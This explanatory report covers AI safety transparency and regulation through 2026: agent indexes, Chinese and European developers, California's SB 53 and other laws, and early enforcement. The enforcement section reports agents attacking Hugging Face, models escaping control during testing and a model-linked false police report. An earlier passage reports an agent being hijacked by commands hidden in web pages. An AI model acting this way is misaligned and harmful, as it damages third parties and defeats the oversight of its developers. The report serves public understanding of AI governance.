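Many companies sell AI agents without training a model of their own. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They searched public documents and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each agent, including eight about safety. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments.

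The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The share of missing entries was highest for agents that automate office work, at 66%, and lowest for chat assistants, at 44%. For 25 of the 30 agents, the companies had published no results of their own safety tests. Only three agents had documented testing by outsiders, and all three came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries.

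Outside China, most agent builders rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they may assume that the model's developer has already done the testing. But the developer usually tests the model without the tools, memory and permissions that the builder adds, and those additions determine much of what an agent can do. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

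Perplexity's Comet is an agent that controls a web browser and carries out whole tasks with little chance for the user to intervene. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no outside testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against hijacking. In 2025 security researchers found that the agent could be made to follow commands hidden in a web page's text.

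Builders of office agents follow a different set of voluntary practices. HubSpot, whose agents run on OpenAI's models, has security and privacy certifications and hired a firm to try to break into its system, but did not publish the results. Across the index, ten agents had no documented safety framework, but only five had no documented compliance standard. Business customers often require compliance certificates before they buy. HubSpot could also test the standard configurations it offers, though it could not test every use, because its customers decide what an agent may do.

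The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found much the same pattern, with plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions can't show whether these gaps are closing, because the second covers fewer agents in more depth and uses different criteria.

### Reports to the G7

American indexes tend to leave out Japanese firms such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, but all three filed reports under the G7's voluntary code of conduct. A September 2025 OECD report compared the first 20 submissions, and the Future of Life Institute describes that report as one of the first comparisons of how companies manage AI risks.

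The OECD's comparison shows that interest in these practices extends beyond the companies that build the most powerful models. It can't show how well organisations follow them, because participants described their own conduct. Participation was also voluntary, and a careless firm would probably not file a report.

### China

DeepSeek was among the 17 companies that signed the Chinese industry alliance's safety pledge in December 2024. The signatories promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models, protect data and be more open about how their models work. Western companies had made many of the same promises at the White House and in Seoul.

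It is hard to find out what came of the pledge. Staufer and colleagues used it only to help decide which developers were important enough to include. The Future of Life Institute gave developers without a framework a little credit for signing relevant commitments, but one reviewer called those commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

The leading Chinese developers differ in what they publish. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, was the only one to answer the institute's survey. It was also the only one of the five Chinese agent developers in the agent index with a published safety or trust framework. The institute says Z.ai has no published framework, but the institute was looking for a full policy on dangerous capabilities, while more general documents on responsible AI also counted in the agent index. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had public information for only one of the eight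 safety entries.

Chinese developers have published a fair amount about how they build models but much less about what could go wrong. Alibaba earned no points for disclosing risks in the 2025 transparency index, although the institute's reviewers praised it for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek was more open about computing power than Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. It disclosed its hardware and how long the final training run took, while Anthropic and OpenAI earned no points in that area.

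One explanation is that Chinese companies have less need for voluntary promises because Chinese law already requires them to register algorithms, assess security before launch and label generated content. Companies also follow official standards that are formally optional, and they prepare for new rules while these are still drafts. The Future of Life Institute accepts that this may partly explain why they make so few public pledges.

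This argument explains the shortage of pledges better than the shortage of published results. A company that has already tested a model for the regulator could publish a summary with little extra work, and Z.ai faces the same laws as Moonshot but discloses more. Chinese open-weight models also have many users abroad, who can't read what the company told the authorities. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules so that they would not judge the companies by American habits. The final report still called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

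Chinese speakers worked on both the agent index and the transparency index, which makes language less of a problem, although they could have missed documents that were hard to find.

### Mistral and xAI

Mistral and xAI, the two lowest-scoring companies outside China, both signed the Seoul commitments. Mistral is French and has to comply with the EU's AI Act, while xAI is American and competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic.

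xAI adopted the main documents late, and their contents are weak. It publishes a safety framework, system cards and some of the hidden instructions it gives its models. But the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and for the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the survey. Mistral has published no safety framework. Its transparency score fell by 37 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest drop of any company in both editions. Part of that drop may be because Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025.

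Mistral's small size is a weak excuse, since AI21 Labs and Writer are also small and did well on transparency. A better defence is that its models are less capable than the leaders' and so add less danger. The institute's rules guarantee a place for at least one European company, whereas most of the others qualified because of how capable their models are. xAI can't use this defence, because Wan and colleagues chose it for its position at the technical frontier.

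Leaders' views don't explain the pattern either. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of advanced AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the company's record fits their statements. Elon Musk has warned about those risks for years and supported an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, but the institute's reviewers saw a gap between his statements and xAI's actions.

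Neither company had signed the White House commitments of 2023 or belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when the 2025 transparency index came out. They may have had less contact with the companies where these practices were already routine, or they may have stayed away because they did not want to adopt the practices. The scores are consistent with either explanation. xAI has since signed the White House accord of September 2026, which commits it to hiring an outside auditor. The institute had stopped collecting evidence three months earlier, so xAI's F does not reflect the accord.

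## What changed when laws required the practices

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China have passed rules that require some of what developers first did voluntarily. Many of the firms that had already adopted system cards, safety frameworks and labels are now legally required to have them.

| Practice | Rule | Whom it binds | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 |
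| Safety frameworks | California's SB 53 | The same developers, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| Safety frameworks | New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety frameworks and yearly outside audits | Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
| Safety frameworks and outside testing | EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
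| Labels | China's labelling measures | Generators and platforms | 1 September 2025 |
| Labels | California's AI Transparency Act | Generators with more than a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 |
| Labels | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Generators, and organisations that publish deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |

A later act postponed California's labelling law from 1 January to 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

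### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) sets two levels of disclosure requirements. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report by the day it launches a new model, with basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. A developer above the revenue threshold must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes this information counts as the report.

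The 2023 White House pledge set no deadline for publishing reports on new models. Google took 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish its report, and xAI took 42 days after releasing Grok 4. Both delays would probably be illegal under California's SB 53.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control.

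SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. A company's framework only has to describe its approach to using third parties. Developers also don't have to publish reports on models they use only internally, because that duty begins when they make a model available to others. Large developers instead send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

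Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a report, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### How lawmakers copied existing practice

The legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The leading companies' frameworks already covered most of the ten subjects that the law now requires, such as danger thresholds and the security of model weights.

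The law leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the company, so a developer could set very high thresholds, attach weak safeguards to them and still meet the requirement to describe its approach to both. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and three others, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, wanted amendments.

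The EU's code of practice also drew heavily on existing industry practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), by Stelling and another group of colleagues, compares the third draft of the code with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies. A relevant passage can be much weaker than the measure it resembles, and the researchers say they did not judge compliance. Still, these precedents make it hard to argue that the code's drafters invented its demands.

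The final code, published in July 2025, is more specific than SB 53 in several places. It calls for outside evaluators to test the most capable models, with some exceptions. According to Zhu, signatories must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, include a changelog with each update that explains how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both must still comply with the AI Act itself.

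New York and Illinois then copied California. New York amended its RAISE Act after the governor complained that the original was too vague, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended act as aligned with SB 53. But developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and the state is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

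Illinois went further in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, which will check whether a developer complies with the Illinois law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The same lawyers describe the state laws as a patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. The second description seems more accurate for a developer that already publishes a framework in California, except for the audits.

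### Labels, and the practices no law took up

Labeling laws went well beyond what firms were doing. Only 38% of the image generators that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined used any machine-readable mark, and even fewer added a visible one.

China requires generators to add visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms to check for that metadata and tell users what they find. California's law applies first to generators, which must embed hidden information about a file's origin, let users add a visible label and provide a free detector for their own content. Large platforms don't have to show people this information until 1 January 2027. Since Indicator found that platforms often fail to recognise or display labels, the first stage of the law may have little visible effect. Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers generated text as well as images, sound and video, and requires organisations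 that publish deepfakes to disclose them.

A separate California law also required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026, although publishing such details had never become an industry norm.

No law in the table requires a bug bounty. SB 53 makes developers publish a way for people to contact them, but a researcher who uses it has no right to payment or protection from a lawsuit. The EU code mentions bounties only as one of several methods a developer can use. Legislators may have found little to copy, since only two developers run standing programmes that pay for jailbreaks.

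The laws also don't require developers to offer indemnities for copyright claims, which customers can negotiate themselves. None of the three states can order a developer to hold back a model simply because it looks dangerous. But if a company promises in its own framework to withhold a model in certain circumstances, releasing it in those circumstances would now violate SB 53. By making some voluntary promises enforceable, the law gives companies a reason to be careful about which ones they write down.

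### Anthropic's second framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its older, more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so she finds it especially worrying that the company put its detailed commitments where the law could not enforce them. She argues that if the most cautious developer does the minimum, others will too.

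Anthropic had partly answered this when it introduced the document in December 2025, saying that its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. Separating the two has some merit, because a company that can be fined for missing its own targets will set easier ones, while a voluntary policy lets it aim higher. OpenAI also keeps its legal and voluntary frameworks separate.

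The compliance framework matches or exceeds the voluntary policy in some respects. In it, Anthropic promises an itemised changelog as well as the justification that SB 53 requires. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance framework, where a court can enforce them. Zhu found that Anthropic's explanation of the rewrite did not mention the move, so a reader of the voluntary policy could easily conclude that the company had dropped the audits.

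The changelog is also hard to check. It lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from the website that hosted them. Readers can see what the company says it changed but cannot compare the texts. This is a serious defect in a document meant for legal accountability, and keeping the old versions online would fix it.

Gallagher's criticism is right about the core of the arrangement, since Anthropic can weaken its detailed safeguards against biological weapons without changing the document it wrote for SB 53. The law does apply to the voluntary policy in one way, by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that sincerely announces a policy and later abandons it probably wouldn't break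 the law.

### Requests from the US government

In June 2026 the federal government began to influence releases without any new statute. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The title of an October 2026 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

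Anthropic's withdrawal was compulsory. OpenAI's restriction was voluntary under the legal test because nobody had ordered it, but the company had just seen a rival lose its best products and could reasonably expect the same if it refused. OpenAI and Anthropic faced no comparable threat when they agreed in 2024 to let the American institute test their models, so the same conduct in late 2026 is much weaker evidence of a voluntary norm.

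SB 53 also differs from these requests because developers and the public can read it. The administration had still not published its framework in early November. Without it, outsiders can't tell what the government asks for, or whether a company that delays a model is following its own policy, a private request or a guess about what officials want.

### Before and after the duties began

Developers have published system cards on time more often since the lapses of early 2025. Legal requirements probably helped, but the improvement began in August 2025, when the EU's duties had applied for only days, SB 53 had not passed, and critics had been complaining for months.

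Reporting still has gaps when a company updates a model. Google issued no new model card when it updated Deep Think in February 2026, six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The law requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

In Zhu's collection, completed nine months after SB 53 took effect, no developer published its first safety framework because of the law. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, the five with a published framework are all American and probably large enough for SB 53 to cover, but all five published before the law passed. The other four, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, have not published one, and their models probably fall below the law's computing threshold. Mistral may have a framework that only the AI Office has seen,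 because it signed the EU code, which requires developers to submit the document but not to publish it in full.

Companies also did not become clearer about their revisions. In the three revisions before 2026 for which Zhu could calculate a rate, companies did not clearly announce 60% of material changes, compared with 67% in the five from 2026. The share of changes they left out completely rose from 23% to 35%. Only two companies appear in both periods, and Google DeepMind's rate fell while Anthropic's rose. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU code, was in the middle of the group.

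Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law mattered. The comparison also covers Anthropic's voluntary policy, but the company treats its compliance framework as the document SB 53 governs. The comparison does show that requiring companies to justify changes doesn't necessarily lead them to list those changes. A company can explain at length why it made its safeguards less prescriptive without identifying any safeguard it removed.

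xAI may have fallen short of even that duty. In June 2026 it made 44 material changes to its framework, and Zhu found no published account of them. If that framework is the one xAI uses to comply with SB 53, the company had 30 days to publish a justification. One of the changes removed its numerical limit on lying. Breaking that limit in August 2025 had carried no legal penalty, but doing so in 2026 could have cost $1 million. It isn't known whether this influenced xAI's decision, but deleting the number removed the risk.

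By early 2026, outside testers had not gained much time to evaluate models. Anthropic had signed the EU code, which sets a standard of 20 business days for testing, but it gave Apollo its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before release. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so later releases will be better evidence of the code's effect.

The evidence on labels is also early and discouraging. Indicator and WITNESS found no public detector at about half the companies they examined just after California began requiring one, though some of those companies may be too small for the law to cover.

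### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have sought any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026)). That month the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter about sexual images made with Grok, which SB 53 does not cover (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)).

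The break-in at Hugging Face led to the first major case. Bonta's office investigated, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its internal policies.

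The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. One likely reason is the way SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. If a developer loses control of a model, the incident counts only if it causes death or injury, creates harm on a catastrophic scale, or involves the model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. Breaking into another company's computers may meet none of these conditions. (Unfair competition law can also punish breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.)

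OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the California attorney general's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Four nonprofit groups have sued more companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police, which ABC News linked to an Anthropic model. Private groups can't sue for penalties under SB 53, so they too had to use the older Unfair Competition Law.

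These cases could change the legal effect of a voluntary promise. A court may not be able to make a company keep a pledge, but it can penalise the company for falsely telling customers that it was keeping one. If California wins on that point, developers will have to either honour their public assurances or make fewer of them.

OpenAI had asked for a stronger statute before either suit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company, which had opposed SB 53, made the request in August. A tougher law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so the request fits its commercial interests as well as its stated concern for safety.

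Regulators elsewhere are at an earlier stage. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' internal tests. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers would not apply to the incidents that prompted the investigations.

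### Light penalties and flexible rules

Gallagher argues that the American laws give companies little reason to behave differently. When she wrote in early 2026, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equalled about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Anthropic's size, the maximum would be about $600 million.

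She thinks self-written standards are the more basic problem. Audits alone would not solve it, because an auditor checking Anthropic against its own compliance framework would probably find that the company had followed it. The same could happen in Illinois from 2028.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 does not prescribe specific standards. He argues that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. Developers' recent experience partly supports him. Anthropic found that its models had become too capable for most of its quick tests for biological risk to be useful. If a 2023 law had required those tests, companies would now have to run them for no good reason.

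Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards, but she doesn't think the companies should either. American companies follow accounting rules that an independent board writes under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such body exists yet, and one would need the scarce experts whom developers and evaluators are already trying to hire.

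Ball's argument supports flexibility about tests better than flexibility about consequences. A legislature can require a specific safeguard for every danger threshold, or require a company to list each promise it weakens, without knowing how to measure a model's skill in biology. Neither rule would become outdated when models improve.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so if Congress followed the recommendation, publishing a framework would again be voluntary in the United States. Developers that sell in Europe would still need one for the AI Office.
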